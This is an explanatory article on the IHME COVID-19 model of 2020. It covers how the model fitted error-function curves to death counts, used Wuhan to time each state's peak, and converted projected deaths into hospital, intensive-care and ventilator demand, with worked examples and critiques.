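# The IHME COVID-19 hospital-demand model of 2020: its projections, its revisions and its use in policy

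## What was the IHME model, and what did it project in March 2020?

The IHME COVID-19 model was a statistical model of the coronavirus epidemic in the United States. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research institute at the University of Washington in Seattle, published the first version on 26 March 2020. It estimated how many people would die in each state on each day of the next four months, and how many hospital beds, intensive-care beds and ventilators (breathing machines) patients would need. It projected about 81,000 deaths nationwide. IHME put the results on a public website and promised to update them daily. Within three days, Deborah Birx, the White House's coronavirus response coordinator, mentioned them on national television.

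### The institute and its first client

IHME is part of the university's School of Medicine. The Gates Foundation and the state of Washington funded its founding in 2007 and its COVID-19 work. Christopher Murray, a physician and health economist, was its director in 2020 and still is. In the early 1990s he started the Global Burden of Disease study, an assessment of health conditions across countries, which he still leads. According to UW News' *With landmark 10-year investment, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation* (2026), the Gates Foundation has just given IHME another $540.2 million, largely to extend that study.

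Much of the Global Burden of Disease study is estimated, because many countries keep poor records of who dies and of what. IHME's researchers fill the gaps with statistical models. That background may explain why they used death counts to model the new epidemic.

The COVID-19 model began as a local project to help UW Medicine, the University of Washington's hospital system, prepare its four hospitals. The early work covered only King and Snohomish counties in Washington state. The modellers treated one nursing facility there, Life Care in Kirkland, as a separate population because its outbreak had been so intense. IHME's *New COVID-19 forecasts* (2020), the press release that accompanied the first projections, lists requests from the medical school and from other hospital systems and state governments that wanted to know when COVID-19 would overwhelm them.

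UW Medicine acted on the numbers at once. It suspended non-urgent surgery, and over two weeks the use of its hospitals by patients without COVID-19 fell by 14%. It also planned to increase bed capacity temporarily by 65%, through measures such as converting operating rooms, recovery rooms and hallways. Intensive-care nurses were harder to add because the system had very few ways of finding more. IHME's *Our COVID-19 forecasting model, otherwise known as "the Chris Murray Model"* (2020), posted on 2 April, still described the institute's work as a "hospital planning tool". Hospital planners need to know when the peak will come and how high it will be, and have much less need to know what might happen in the autumn.

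### Late March 2020

On the day of the release, Johns Hopkins University had counted nearly 1,200 deaths and more than 82,000 confirmed cases in the United States, according to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site. The country had just passed China and Italy to record the most cases in the world, though nobody knew how many people had caught the virus.

That same week, from 23 to 27 March, the Office of Inspector General at the federal health department, HHS, interviewed administrators at 323 hospitals by telephone for its report *Hospital Experiences Responding to the COVID-19 Pandemic*. The administrators described severe shortages of testing supplies and often waited seven days or longer for test results. One said that "millions [of tests] are needed, and we only have hundreds." They feared that a surge of patients would overwhelm their hospitals and expected to run short of ventilators,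 although no hospital in the survey had yet begun to limit ventilator use. They asked the government for predictive models, among other things.

The best-known model at the time came from Imperial College London. Ten days earlier, *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020) had simulated the epidemic in Britain and the United States. Without control measures or changes in behaviour, a case Ferguson and colleagues called unlikely, 81% of Americans would catch the virus and 2.2 million would die. Demand for intensive care would peak at more than thirty times the supply. A milder package of measures, in which the sick isolated themselves, their households quarantined and older people kept their distance, might halve the deaths, but hundreds of thousands of people would still die and intensive-care units would still be overwhelmed. These scenarios were designed for choosing a national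 strategy and did not show how many beds a particular hospital would need on a given date.

### Two ways to model an epidemic

According to *Pandemic velocity*, a later forecasting paper, most COVID-19 models were compartmental models, which epidemiologists have used for over a century. These models sort a population into groups by disease state. In the common SEIR version, the groups are the susceptible, the exposed (who have caught the virus but cannot yet pass it on), the infectious and the removed (who have recovered or died). Equations move people from each group to the next at set rates. The number of new infections on a given day depends on how many people are infectious, how many susceptible people they meet, and how often a meeting passes on the virus.

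The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people whom one infected person infects. Ferguson and colleagues assumed R was 2.4 at the start of the epidemic. At that value, ten cases lead to 24, and those 24 lead to about 58. When R is below 1, each round of infection is smaller than the last, so the epidemic shrinks.

R can fall because people meet less often, or because so many have become immune that infectious people mostly meet others who cannot catch the disease. If a model holds behaviour fixed, R can fall only through immunity. In the simplest compartmental model with a starting R of 2.4, the epidemic keeps growing until about 58% of the population has caught the virus (1 − 1/2.4), and many more catch it as the wave declines. This is why the projected death tolls were so large. Imperial projected that 81% of some 330 million Americans would be infected, or about 267 million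 people. At a little over eight deaths per thousand infections, that gives 2.2 million deaths.

In curve fitting, the modeller chooses a mathematical shape that epidemics seem to follow, adjusts its height, timing and steepness until it passes close to the deaths already recorded, and uses the rest of the curve as the forecast. The model does not represent susceptible people, contact between people or R. For total deaths, IHME chose an S-shaped curve called the Gaussian error function, which makes daily deaths rise and fall in a symmetrical bell. In its *Science & Tech Spotlight*, the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, used IHME's model as its example of a statistical model and Imperial's as its example of a mechanistic one. It noted that researchers can change the assumed amount of contact between people in a mechanistic model and run it again, whereas a statistical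 projection usually assumes that past trends will continue and is likely to go wrong if people change their behaviour.

GAO and the health policy organisation KFF, in its *COVID-19 Models*, both put the Imperial model in the SEIR family. But Ferguson and colleagues describe a simulation that follows individuals through households, schools and workplaces, which is closer to what KFF calls an agent-based model. The labels are therefore imprecise, which matters for judging IHME's reasons.

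### Why deaths, and why a curve

IHME's team objected first to random mixing, the assumption that everyone in a population is equally likely to meet everyone else. Models that used it generally projected that 25% to 70% of the population would eventually catch the virus. Wuhan, the Chinese city where the pandemic began, imposed strict distancing on 23 January. By 15 March, when new infections there were down to one a day or fewer, less than 0.5% of its population had been confirmed as cases. Confirmed cases are an unreliable measure, as the team argued elsewhere. But Ferguson and colleagues cited analyses suggesting that 40% to 50% of infections had gone undetected, and even doubling Wuhan's figure brings it only to about 1%.

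This argument against compartmental models in general is weaker than it first appears. Wuhan's epidemic stopped after the authorities sharply reduced contact between people, and a compartmental model can represent that with a lower contact rate. Imperial's simulation did not rely on simple random mixing, and the Imperial team had already run it with several kinds of distancing. The objection therefore applies to the simplest models, run with behaviour held fixed. Others have still kept making it, and *The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic*, published in 2024, makes much the same complaint about treating a varied population as uniform.

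The team had a stronger argument about the data. South Korea was testing its population aggressively, while American laboratories had so few tests that doctors mostly kept them for the severely ill. A jump in American cases could therefore mean more infections or just more testing. Ali Mokdad, a professor at IHME, told the Minnesota television station FOX 9 (*Washington COVID-19 model based on different assumptions*) that without enough testing to establish who had the virus, the team found it very hard to rely on susceptible-infected-recovered models. His colleague Abraham Flaxman explained the alternative in Nautilus' *Be Wary of a Model That Shows a Decline in COVID-19 Deaths* (2020): "we can count deaths and people in hospital beds."

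Death counts were also useful to the team because its clients were hospitals. Severe COVID-19 progresses fairly predictably at each age, so the number of deaths is a reasonable guide to the number of patients who need a bed.

Deaths lag well behind infections. IHME estimated that patients who died had entered hospital eight to ten days earlier. Ferguson and colleagues allowed about five days from infection to symptoms and another five from symptoms to hospital. Together, these figures imply that a typical death on 26 March came from an infection in roughly the first week of the month. The American deaths recorded by then therefore provided very little information about what American distancing would achieve, and the team had to get that information elsewhere.

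### The projections of 26 March

IHME's forecasters published the main figures that day in *Forecasting COVID-19 impact on hospital bed-days, ICU-days, ventilator days and deaths* (2020). Each figure has a 95% interval, a range that should contain the true value 95 times in 100. IHME calls this an uncertainty interval, and Lohr likens it to an ordinary confidence interval in *COVID-19 Prediction Models, Explained with Pictures*.

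| Projection for the United States | Central estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths over four months | 81,114 | 38,242 to 162,106 |
| Excess demand for hospital beds at the peak | 64,175 | 7,977 to 251,059 |
| Excess demand for intensive-care beds at the peak | 17,380 | 2,432 to 57,955 |
| Ventilators in use at the peak | 19,481 | 9,767 to 39,674 |

(The abstract on IHME's website has 17,309 intensive-care beds in place of 17,380, a trivial difference.)

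Excess demand means the beds needed beyond those normally free, which the team calculated from each state's licensed beds and their average occupancy. The central estimates of excess demand were about 7% of the country's hospital beds and about a quarter of its intensive-care beds. The model projected a national peak in the second week of April, less than three weeks away, with more than 2,300 deaths a day. Some states would not peak until May. Forty-one states would need more intensive-care beds than they had available, and eleven of those might have to add 50% or more. The largest percentage shortfalls in total beds were in states such as New York, New Jersey, Connecticut and Michigan.

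The top of the projected range for deaths is about four times the bottom. For excess beds it is more than thirty times the bottom, so the same projection was compatible with a modest national shortage and with a catastrophic one. The bed range is so wide partly because the shortage is the number of beds needed minus the number free, so a moderate error in the need becomes a large proportional error in the shortage. The bed estimate also changed quickly. GeekWire reported that by 27 March the projected shortage had dropped to 49,292, with the death total unchanged.

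The ventilator figure is the number of machines in use. The team had no state-by-state data on how many machines hospitals owned, so it could only warn of potentially large gaps. GeekWire nevertheless reported a shortage of 19,000, and IHME said in its own press release that demand for ventilators would far exceed capacity.

IHME projected that after the peak, national demand for hospital care would fall more slowly than it had risen, partly because the states would peak at different times. Demand would ease through late April and May and last into June. IHME expected deaths nationwide to fall below 10 a day, its threshold for the end of the wave, sometime between 31 May and 6 June.

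The projections assumed that every state would have at least three of four kinds of government order in place within a week and would keep them in force throughout the epidemic. The four were school closures, closures of non-essential businesses, stay-at-home orders and severe travel restrictions. Murray warned in the press release that the trajectory would change "dramatically for the worse" if people eased off. The 95% intervals covered uncertainty about the curve assuming the measures were in place, but not the chance that a governor would refuse to impose them or would lift them early.

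The condition also explains most of the difference between IHME's projection of 81,114 deaths and Imperial's of 2.2 million, which was about 27 times as high. Imperial's projection was for a country that did nothing, while IHME's was for one that closed down within a week and stayed closed.

IHME went on revising its COVID-19 models until December 2022. Three versions from the spring of 2020 matter here:

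- 26 March 2020: the March model, which fitted a curve to deaths, with Wuhan as its one completed epidemic.
- Early April to 29 April 2020: the April model, a series of revised versions that still relied on curve fitting. IHME (2020) announced a major update in the series on 5 April.
- 4 May 2020: the May model, a hybrid in which IHME (2020) joined the fitted curve to a model of disease transmission.

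## How did it turn a few weeks of deaths into a whole epidemic curve?

When IHME's team wrote up the March model, 31 states had reported a COVID-19 death, 19 had not, and none had finished its first wave. The team could still project each state's deaths because it assumed that deaths in every state would follow the same kind of curve. Three numbers determined each state's curve. Where a state's own record was too short to estimate them, the team took them from other places, especially Wuhan.

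### The curve

The curve describes the cumulative death rate, which is the number of people who have died so far divided by the population. Its equation is

$$D(t) = \frac{p}{2}\left(1 + \frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi}}\int_0^{\alpha(t-\beta)} e^{-\tau^2}\,d\tau\right)$$

Here t is the number of days since the state passed a starting threshold. The integral, with the factor in front of it, is the Gaussian error function, a standard S-shaped function that climbs from −1 to 1. Adding 1 and multiplying by p/2 makes it climb from 0 to p, so p is the death rate at which the wave ends. The curve is steepest on day β, and a larger α makes the epidemic shorter and more abrupt. IHME's documentation for CurveFit, the program that did the fitting, calls p the level, β the inflection and α the slope.

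Differentiating D gives the daily death rate:

$$D'(t) = \frac{p\,\alpha}{\sqrt{\pi}}\; e^{-\alpha^2 (t-\beta)^2}$$

The exponent depends on the square of t − β, so daily deaths are the same ten days before day β as ten days after it. The graph is a symmetrical bell that peaks at pα/√π on day β. On that day the integral in the first equation is zero, so D equals p/2, which means exactly half the deaths have occurred. If a state has 700 deaths by its peak, the curve gives a final total of 1,400.

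According to *Appendix B* (2020), IHME's technical account of the method, the team chose the error function because it fitted the available data better than the logistic function, another S-shaped curve, which the team had tried first. The team did not derive the shape from how the virus spreads. The logistic curve is also symmetrical, so it would have built in the same even split. The team considered lopsided curves too, including one that a member had devised, but kept the symmetrical one. In March almost all of the data came from epidemics that were still growing, so they were a poor test of how well a curve described the decline.

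Aravkin (2020), who worked on the model at IHME, gave practical reasons for using a fixed formula. Its parameters are easy to interpret, it picks out a trend from noisy counts, and its assumptions made long-term forecasting "feasible and stable". The stability comes from the formula, because a more flexible curve would follow the recorded deaths more closely but could take almost any path after the last data point.

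### A common starting line

Epidemics began on different dates in different places, so the team needed a day zero. It chose the day on which cumulative deaths passed exp(−15) of the population, or about 0.31 per million. That is about three deaths in a state of 10 million people and twelve in California. The team had tested several thresholds and kept the one after which death rates climbed at the most similar pace from place to place. (Some web copies of the March paper print the threshold as 1e-15, which would be one death per quadrillion people. IHME's April preprint, *Forecasting the impact of the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic*, has it correctly as exp(−15).)

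Places also differ in age, and COVID-19 killed old people at far higher rates than young ones. A death rate from northern Italy would therefore be too high for a forecast of a young state such as Utah. The team corrected for this with indirect standardisation. It took the average pattern of death rates by age from China, Italy, South Korea and the United States, and calculated the overall death rate that pattern would produce in each place, given its residents' ages. To use one place's observed death rate in another's forecast, it multiplied that rate by the second place's calculated rate divided by the first's. Suppose the average pattern implies 20 deaths per million in an Italian region and 10 in an American state. An observed Italian rate of 8 per million then becomes 4 in that state's forecast. The team repeated this for every location, so each state had its own age-adjusted version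 of the data from all the others. The correction covered only age, and the team listed chronic lung disease, population density and public transport among the factors it left out.

Only 27 states had passed the threshold death rate, and the team fitted the model to them together with 44 provinces and regions in other countries. The other 23 states had no curve to fit, so the team estimated when each would cross the threshold. Although it distrusted case counts, it took the state's current number of confirmed cases and looked at how long other places had needed to get from that many cases to the threshold. The average and spread of those times gave a range of probable crossing dates, and the model projected the same kind of death curve for the state as for the others from the crossing date onwards.

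### Counting the days before distancing

The model represented distancing in each state by a single number, or covariate. The team counted the days from when the state crossed the threshold until at least three of the four government measures were in force. Each day counted as 1 with no measures in force, 0.67 with one, 0.334 with two and zero with three or four.

Suppose a state spends three days past the threshold with no orders at all. It closes its schools, and six days later it closes non-essential businesses as well. After another six days a stay-at-home order brings the number of measures to three. Its total is

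3 × 1 + 6 × 0.67 + 6 × 0.334 = 9.02

so 15 calendar days become about nine equivalent days of unchecked growth. Only the number of orders matters here. Closing the schools counts for as much as telling everyone to stay at home, and people who stayed in before their governor told them to do not count at all. The team itself called these equivalences arbitrary. It also acknowledged that it had implicitly taken three measures to be enough for a path like Wuhan's, when it might take all four.

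The model assumed that every state would have three measures in place within a week, so inaction could add at most seven days to a state's count, even if its governor showed little sign of acting.

The team next used data from Wuhan, where cumulative deaths kept growing exponentially for some time after the lockdown, partly because people already infected continued to die. It combined that period, adjusted for the usual delay between falling ill and dying, with each state's count of days. It then rescaled the results so that Wuhan's value was 1.

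The March description gives no formula for "combined", but addition is the natural reading. *Appendix B* puts the period from closure to peak at 21 days for the versions of mid-April, and Wuhan had all four measures in place within six days of reaching the threshold. If six days is taken as Wuhan's count, a rough calculation gives the state in the example a score of (9 + 21)/(6 + 21), or about 1.11. A state that closed down before it reached the threshold scores 21/27, or 0.78. Wuhan's 21-day lag makes up most of both the numerator and the denominator for every state, so states with quite different records of government action score fairly close to 1.

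### What Wuhan supplied

The March model averaged two types of curve. The distancing number determined β, the date of the peak, in one type and p, the final death rate, in the other. So late closures could delay the peak in the first type and make the epidemic larger in the second.

A multiplier linked each place's distancing number to its epidemic curve. For the peak date, *Appendix B* gives the rule as β = multiplier × distancing number. Wuhan's distancing number is 1, so a multiplier fitted to Wuhan is the number of days Wuhan took to get from the threshold to its peak. With that multiplier, a state with a distancing number of 1.11 would take 11% longer, and a state with 0.78 would take 22% less time. The team held the multipliers close to their Wuhan values because Wuhan was the only place in its data where a general epidemic had run its course.

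Wuhan closed down only once, so it could not show how the peak moves when closures come later. The team assumed that the delay lengthened in proportion to the score, and drew a straight line through zero and the one point Wuhan provided. It was also unclear whether an American stay-at-home order was comparable with the Wuhan lockdown, though this would have mattered less if there had been a second completed epidemic to check the line against. *Forecasting the impact of the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic* records that by 14 April the team could use 13 locations that had peaked, in China, Italy, Spain and Washington state.

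The rest of the fit let places differ. CurveFit is a mixed-effects model. It estimates an average value for each parameter across all places (the fixed effect) and a departure from that average for each place (the random effect). For α the rule is

α in a given state = exp(average + local departure)

and the exponential is there to keep α above zero. A state with a long record of deaths can pull its own value well away from the average. A state with five days of data stays close to it, because five days are weak evidence of anything unusual. Statisticians call this borrowing strength, and it is a standard and sensible way to handle many small samples. It helps less when every sample stops at the same stage. Seventy places that are all still climbing can teach one another about the climb.

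The program compared the curve with the logarithm of the cumulative death rate. On that scale a 10% error counts the same whether a state has had ten deaths or a thousand, so New York did not dominate the fit. *Appendix B* also lists limits on the parameters. For example, the final death rate could not exceed exp(−6), or about 2,500 per million. For the whole country that would be roughly 820,000 deaths, ten times the March projection.

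### From next week to July

Each type of curve had two variants. The short-range variant let the multiplier move away from its Wuhan value if a different value fit the state's own deaths better. The long-range variant held it closer to the Wuhan value. The team wanted the forecast for the next few days to follow the local data and the forecast for June to follow Wuhan's epidemic, the only one that had ended.

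The model combined its short-range and long-range variants by taking a weighted average of their daily increases in the logarithm of the death rate. On the day of the last recorded death, the short-range variant had all the weight. The long-range variant's weight then rose linearly, reaching 100% at the end of the forecast.

A blend of this kind need not be perfectly symmetrical, even though each curve in it is. The states also peak at different times, which makes the national curve lopsided. But none of the curves combined in the forecast had a long tail or a plateau of its own.

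IHME's 95% intervals in March combined uncertainty from the fit with variation between places, which was the larger source. The fit chose the parameter values that minimized the mismatch between curve and data. The more a slight change in those values worsened the mismatch, the more precisely the data determined them and the narrower the interval was. A state with no usable death data had an interval that reflected how widely other places differed, and the interval narrowed as the state's own data came in. The team then simulated many possible curves for each state and added them across states to get a range for the country.

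These intervals measure how precisely the data determine p, α and β if the bell curve is the right shape, but they don't account for the chance that it is the wrong one. The error model in *Appendix B* also treats the errors in the daily cumulative totals as independent, even though each total includes the previous day's. If yesterday's figure was too high, today's probably is too. Twenty cumulative totals therefore contain much less information than twenty independent measurements, and a method that ignores this will produce intervals that are too narrow. According to Aravkin, the team dropped this approach on 5 April and began to base its intervals on the size of its past errors.

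### Two curves that agree for two weeks

If a forecaster fits the bell curve to one state's deaths alone, without the data from Wuhan, a forecast made before deaths peak will be badly wrong, even if the curve is exactly the right shape.

Take a state of 10 million people. On one curve the epidemic peaks on day 21 and kills 1,400 people (α = 0.096). On the other it peaks on day 30 and kills 5,600 (α = 0.076). The equation for D gives these cumulative deaths:

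| Days since threshold | Early peak (day 21) | Late peak (day 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 15 | 15 |
| 7 | 40 | 38 |
| 10 | 95 | 88 |
| 14 | 239 | 239 |
| 21 | 700 | 933 |
| 30 | 1,245 | 2,800 |
| End of wave | 1,400 | 5,600 |

For the first two weeks, the two curves are never more than seven deaths a day apart. On day 14 the early-peak curve shows 48 deaths and the late-peak curve 55, a difference that one batch of late death certificates could create or erase. The early-peak curve goes on to peak at 76 deaths a day and the late-peak curve at about 240. A hospital planner looking at the record on day 14 would have no good way to tell which of the two was coming.

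The reason is that the eventual toll, p, depends very strongly on how fast growth slows. On this curve the growth rate of daily deaths is 2α²(β − t), which falls by the same amount every day and reaches zero at the peak. It starts at about 39% a day and loses 1.8 percentage points daily in the early-peak epidemic, compared with about 35% and 1.2 points in the late-peak epidemic. The forecaster has to estimate this daily loss from two weeks of small, irregular counts, and it is much harder to measure than the curve's height or current growth rate.

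More data from before the peak help, but slowly. To choose between the curves, the forecaster needs either to see the peak or to know from other evidence when it will come. Knowing that the peak falls on day 21, for example, rules out the late-peak curve, and the recorded deaths then fix α and p quite tightly. The March model took this timing from Wuhan. It multiplied Wuhan's time to peak by a state's distancing number to get β, which then allowed it to produce a plausible death total.

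*Appendix B* describes a further aid to fitting, used for forecasts made before 17 April, that worked in the same direction. The long-range fit pulled the product αβ towards exp(0.7), or about 2.01, a value the team had estimated from places with plenty of data. In the table, αβ is 2.02 for the early-peak curve and 2.28 for the late-peak one. This pull would favour the early-peak curve and its 1,400 deaths, and the state's own death record would have had very little influence on that.

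This is an old difficulty in epidemic forecasting. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, a study of the 2015–16 Zika outbreaks in Brazil, found that estimates of an outbreak's final size stabilised only when the data extended slightly past the turning point. When the researchers fixed the turning point at an assumed date, the estimates converged sooner, and they were better the closer that date was to the real one. The researchers had grounds for choosing a date because Zika is carried by mosquitoes, whose numbers drop sharply from May each year. IHME used the same method with much less evidence, since the time from lockdown to peak had been observed only once, in one city.

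### Whether there will be a peak at all

The argument so far assumes that the epidemic will peak and concerns only when. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) questioned that assumption too in *Predictability*, a preprint of an article that PNAS later published under a different title. The abstract opens with "No, they can't," in answer to the question in the preprint's full title of whether anyone can precisely forecast the turning point and end of an epidemic that is still spreading.

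They used a simple compartmental model with one extra group, susceptible people in confinement. People enter this group at one rate and leave it at another, either because they have essential jobs or because they stop complying. The epidemic shrinks if enough of them stay in to keep the reproduction number below 1, and above that sharp threshold it keeps growing, but more slowly. In both cases the graph of infections bends downwards in the weeks after a lockdown, so a forecaster who sees the bend can tell that the lockdown is having some effect but not yet whether it is enough to shrink the epidemic.

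Castro and colleagues tested their model on Spain, which closed schools on 11 March and imposed a strict lockdown on 14 March. They fitted it to the cases reported up to 29 March, and it matched them well. But the epidemic reached a peak with only 26% of the parameter values compatible with those cases. With the other 74%, the lockdown slowed the epidemic but did not stop it. The 95% interval ranged from a flattening curve to continued exponential growth.

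Spain's active cases did peak, around 18 April. This is only weak evidence against the 26%, because the forecast assumed the rules in force before 30 March, when the government also shut all non-essential businesses for two weeks. The closure illustrates a separate problem for pandemic forecasters, which is that governments see the same curves and change the conditions in response.

To test whether poor data explained the uncertainty, Castro and colleagues generated complete, noise-free data from their own equations and fitted the model to the growing phase. The possible futures still fanned out widely, and the fit gave a 3% chance that the epidemic was under control, although in the artificial data confinement had failed to control it. The experiment proves slightly less than the paper claims. Perfect data from a known equation determine its parameters exactly, at least in principle, and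 the predictions spread out because the fitting method still allows for some error. But every real count contains error, and the experiment shows that even a small allowance for it grows into a very large range within weeks. The fit also gave a 97% probability to the correct direction, even though its numerical predictions were very uncertain. That is a milder failing than in the Spanish case, where the direction itself was in doubt.

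Castro and colleagues criticised curve-fitting models, naming the generalised logistic and Gompertz curves, which always level off, but did not single out IHME's model. The error function that IHME used also levels off, so daily deaths rise to a peak and then fall towards zero whatever values p, α and β take. The March model therefore could not project an epidemic that slowed down and then carried on, whatever deaths had been recorded. Its intervals could not include that possibility either, because every simulated curve behind them had a peak. IHME assumed that distancing would work, and so avoided the uncertainty that Castro and colleagues found in Spain.

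The two approaches also differ in how much uncertainty remains after the peak. The fall of IHME's curve mirrors its rise, so almost nothing is left to estimate once the peak has passed. When Castro and colleagues refitted their model to Spanish data up to 9 May, three weeks after the peak, the predicted date on which confirmed active cases would drop below 1,000 still had a range of about three months, centred on the end of October.

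## How did it turn deaths into beds, intensive-care places and ventilators?

The fitted curves projected daily deaths in each state. To estimate how many patients hospitals would need to make room for, IHME's team worked backwards from these deaths with a microsimulation, a program that generates imaginary patients one by one and counts how many are in hospital each day. The program treated every projected death as a patient who had entered hospital some days earlier, and added patients who survived their hospital stay. An error in projected deaths therefore caused a roughly proportional error in projected beds. The bed projections also depended on a few hospital inputs, most of which the team had to take from small groups of patients in March.

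### From a death to a ventilator

| Input | March value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Age of each person who dies | Average pattern of deaths by age | China, Italy, South Korea and the United States |
| Time from admission to death | 10 days under age 75, 8 days from 75 up | An international list of individual cases |
| Admissions for each death | A separate ratio for each age group | Italy, China and the United States (509 US admissions, 46 US deaths) |
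| Share of admissions needing intensive care | 24% overall, varying with age | 122 of the 509 US admissions |
| Share of intensive-care patients on a ventilator | 54% | 104 patients in two Chinese studies |
| Length of stay | 12 days, or 8 with intensive care | Individual patient records, and one of the two Chinese studies |

The program first assigned an age to each death, using the same four-country average as the age correction. The team did not rely on American deaths alone because it had only 46, and it thought the nursing-home outbreak in Washington state had skewed them towards older people. The age then determined the date of admission and the number of survivors to add. Most hospital patients in their fifties recover, so a death at that age implies many more surviving patients than a death at 85. For China, the team assumed that every patient classed as severe had gone into hospital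 and that every critical patient had needed intensive care.

The team's March paper is ambiguous about the last input. It gives a stay of 12 days, and "8 days for those admissions with ICU care", which could mean eight days in intensive care as part of a longer stay or eight days in hospital altogether. IHME's notes for its 5 April update settle the question. According to the copy in Manchester Ink Link's *IHME COVID-19 model updated with improving forecasts, including for NH*, 12 days was the figure for all survivors together. Survivors who needed intensive care spent eight days in hospital, all of them in intensive care, and the rest stayed for 15 days. (The notes also put the age boundary for the time to death at 70, where the paper has 75.)

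So in the March model, the sickest survivors went home a week before everyone else. This implausible result probably arose because the 12-day and eight-day figures came from different sets of patients.

### A hundred admissions a day

If patients arrive at a steady rate, the number of beds they occupy is

occupancy = daily admissions × share needing that kind of bed × days of stay

because patients who each stay eight days overlap with those admitted on the seven days before. With the March inputs, 100 admissions a day lead to:

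- 100 × 0.24 × 8 = 192 intensive-care beds
- 192 × 0.54 = about 104 ventilators
- 100 × 12 = 1,200 hospital beds of all kinds

The last line treats the few patients who die as if they stayed as long as the survivors. Admissions rise and fall in a real epidemic, so the team simulated patients individually, but the proportions hardly change. RiverheadLOCAL (2020), a news site on Long Island, reported a first projection for New York State of 48,311 beds at the peak, including 7,667 in intensive care, and 4,141 ventilators. Intensive care makes up 16% of those beds, as in the example, and the number of ventilators is 54% of the number of intensive-care beds.

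Every step is a multiplication, so an error in one input produces the same percentage error in the result. If 30% of admissions need intensive care instead of 24%, the estimate rises from 192 beds to 240. Errors in the same direction compound. If the ratio of admissions to deaths, the intensive-care share and the length of stay are each 20% too high, the estimate of intensive-care beds is 73% too high.

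The projected number of ventilators depended heavily on the share of intensive-care patients assumed to need one, which the March model put at 54%. NSW Health (2020), the health department of the Australian state of New South Wales, collected early reports on ventilation. Of 1,300 intensive-care patients in Lombardy, 88% were on mechanical ventilators, as were 18 of 24 in Seattle. Both reports came out after the March model, so the team could not have used them. At the Lombardy rate, the 192 intensive-care patients in the example would need 169 ventilators instead of 104. IHME soon raised its own rate to 80%. Its 2 April projections, which Manchester Ink Link also reprinted, had 31,782 ventilators for 39,727 intensive-care beds. At 54%, the same patients would have needed about 21,500.

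The ratio of admissions to deaths was uncertain and probably too high. The American figures, which work out at 11.1 admissions per death, came from a report by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, on cases between 12 February and 16 March. The report included only 46 deaths, so chance alone could have put the ratio anywhere from about 9 to 15. The epidemic was also growing fast, so many patients had been admitted too recently for their outcomes to be known. Someone who entered hospital on 12 March and died nine days later would have counted as an admission but not as a death. Missing such deaths would have raised the ratio and made the program add too many survivors. Route Fifty's *One Coronavirus Model Offers More Optimistic Projections* (2020) reported that the team lowered the ratio to 7.1 in early April, using data from several states.

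Errors can also offset one another. The same April revision lengthened the assumed stay in intensive care, so the projected need for intensive-care beds fell much less than the need for beds overall.

IHME's 95% intervals seem to have taken little account of uncertainty in the hospital inputs. For New York, the upper limit for deaths was 26,983, about 2.6 times the central estimate, and the upper limits for beds, intensive-care beds and ventilators were each about 2.5 times theirs. If the team had allowed for uncertainty in the inputs, the intervals should have become wider relative to the central estimate at each step from deaths to ventilators. The similar ratios suggest that the intervals reflected almost nothing but uncertainty about deaths.

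### Beds needed and beds free

With the number of occupied beds from the microsimulation, the team could calculate excess demand:

free beds = licensed beds × (1 − average occupancy)

excess demand = beds needed − free beds, or zero if there are enough

A licensed bed is one that a hospital has official permission to operate. The team took the number of licensed beds and their average occupancy over a year from the American Hospital Association. The association collects these figures in a voluntary survey of most non-federal hospitals, according to *United States Resource Availability for COVID-19*, a report by the Society of Critical Care Medicine. Occupancy averaged 66% nationally and ranged from 54% in Idaho to 80% in Connecticut. Suppose two states each have 10,000 licensed beds and 5,000 COVID-19 patients. With Idaho's occupancy, one state would have 4,600 free beds and be 400 short.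 With Connecticut's, the other would have 2,000 free beds and be 3,000 short.

The team had to estimate intensive-care occupancy. It multiplied each state's occupancy for all beds by the ratio of intensive-care occupancy to overall occupancy in a published study. If a state's intensive-care units were unusually full compared with its hospitals overall, it would have had fewer free intensive-care places than the team calculated.

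In New Hampshire, a small change in the projected number of patients would have greatly changed the projected bed shortage. In late March, Manchester Ink Link reported a projection of about 1,027 patients in hospital at the peak and 1,018 available beds, a shortage of nine. With 5% more patients the shortage would be 60 beds, and with 5% fewer there would be none. The projected intensive-care shortage was less sensitive to such changes, since 73 places were needed beyond the 83 available.

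The national shortage was the sum of the states' shortages. The country had roughly 900,000 hospital beds, of which about 300,000 would normally have been free. On 2 April the team projected a peak need of 262,092 beds, fewer than the number normally free, but still projected a shortage of 87,674. This was because the calculation did not use free beds in one state to cover a shortage in another. Within a state, it assumed that any patient could use any free bed, however far away.

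The team could not subtract supply from demand for ventilators because it had no count of machines by state. The United States had about 98,000 ventilators before the outbreak, and perhaps 70,000 of them would have been free for COVID-19 patients. The March projection of 19,481 in use at the peak was well below that number, so any shortage would have come from how the machines were distributed.

### Staff, surge beds and cancelled operations

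Average occupancy reflects a year with the usual number of planned operations, but by late March many hospitals were already postponing them. A 14% fall in other patients, like UW Medicine's, would lower a hospital's occupancy from 66% to about 57%. Free beds would rise from 34 in every 100 to 43, giving over a quarter more room for COVID-19 patients without adding any beds.

The team measured excess demand against licensed beds, so its figures left out the beds that hospitals and governments were adding. Governor Andrew Cuomo had ordered every hospital in New York to increase its capacity by at least 50%, RiverheadLOCAL reported. The Federal Emergency Management Agency was building a 1,000-bed hospital in a Manhattan convention centre, the Army Corps of Engineers was working on several more sites, and a Navy hospital ship was on its way. Louisiana had secured two 250-bed field hospitals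 and was converting a convention centre to hold another 1,120 beds, an IHME employee wrote in Think Global Health. The same article included a projection that the state would soon need 2.5 times as many intensive-care beds for COVID-19 patients as it had. The added beds would probably have eased the general shortage more than the intensive-care shortage, because a convention centre is poorly suited to intensive care.

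The model overstated the shortage by leaving out cancelled operations and surge beds, but it also left out staff, which made the shortage look smaller. Most American hospitals employ enough people for their usual occupancy, so they may have no nurse for a patient placed in an empty licensed bed. The team acknowledged in March that the shortage of staff could be even larger than the shortage of beds, and repeated the warning in *Forecasting the impact of the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic*. It listed overtime, retraining, volunteers and rehiring people who had recently left as possible remedies, but did not estimate the size of the staff shortage.

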